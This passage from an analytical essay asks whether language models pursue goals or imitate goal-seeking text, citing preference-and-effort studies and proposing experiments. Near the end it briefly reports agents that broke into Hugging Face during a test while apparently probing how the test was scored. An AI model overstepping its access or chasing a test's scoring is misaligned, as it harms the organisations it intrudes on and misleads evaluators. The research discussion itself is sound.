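If a preference works as a goal, a model should make more effort to get what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences and could predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, telling it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The prompts came in pairs, one with an outcome the model ranked near the top and the other with an outcome it ranked near the bottom. A panel of three language models compared the results without knowing which outcome each was written for.

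Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could improve their work and that the judges would notice:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred work from the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Success brings an outcome the model ranks high | Success brings an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
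| Success funds something harmful | No funding mentioned | 40.5% |

The prospect of getting the outcomes they had chosen made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could do better work, since an appeal for effort improved it.

The models may have treated the sponsor as fiction. If so, it is odd that harmful outcomes made their work worse, though developers may have trained them to react to harmful requests, real or fictional. The effect of "world-class" is easier to explain as role play, because the word changes what kind of writer the model is supposed to be without adding any reward.

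Models' preferences seem to affect some of their behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which preferences predicted the models' advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. The inferred preferences described what the models did later much better than the preferences the models stated.

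### Is it still imitation?

A critic can reply that all this is imitation of goal-seeking text. The training data includes many descriptions of people who measure twice, rebuild what has fallen down and look for keys, so a good predictor would produce similar text. A reader of Boris the Brave's article makes a milder version of this point. The reader accepts that developers use reinforcement learning, but thinks many of the models' flaws, such as uneven skills that depend heavily on the training data, still come from next-token prediction.

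The reply is plausible for base models, whose training rewarded only prediction, and may be partly right about models after reward training. Post-training seems to refine planning that base models already do, and it could likewise strengthen goal-seeking they learned from text. The agent that collected useless keys was probably following an association of that kind.

The claim that a system is only imitating a persistent person should predict something about how the system will behave. If any amount of persistence and adaptation can count as imitation, calling it imitation gives no reason to deny that the system has a goal. A perfect imitation of someone trying to open a door will open the door if it can. The useful question is then whether the system pursues what such a person would want or whatever its training rewarded.

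Two findings bear on whether a system trained to predict can have goals, but neither settles the question. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, models that made a mistake tended to make more, as an imitator would, unless they had learned through reinforcement learning to reason in writing first. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This suggests an aim shaped by scoring, but people in the training data also look for loopholes, so the agents may have been imitating them.

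Researchers could test whether a model is pursuing an outcome or imitating people who pursue it by further training two copies of the same base model. One copy would learn a task from transcripts of people doing it, and the other from rewards for success alone. Once both succeeded equally often, the researchers would block every method in the transcripts but leave another way to succeed. If people in the transcripts usually give up when their methods fail, an imitator should give up about as often. A system that pursues the outcome should keep trying and sometimes find the remaining method.

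Researchers could then ask both copies to play someone who doesn't care about the task. If the effort disappears, the goal probably belonged to the character. If the model trained on rewards keeps working towards the same outcome whichever character it plays, the goal is better attributed to the system. Researchers could check this by changing the model's internal representation of the outcome without changing the prompt or the character. If the goal is the system's, the model should then work towards the new outcome and change its methods when it meets an obstacle.
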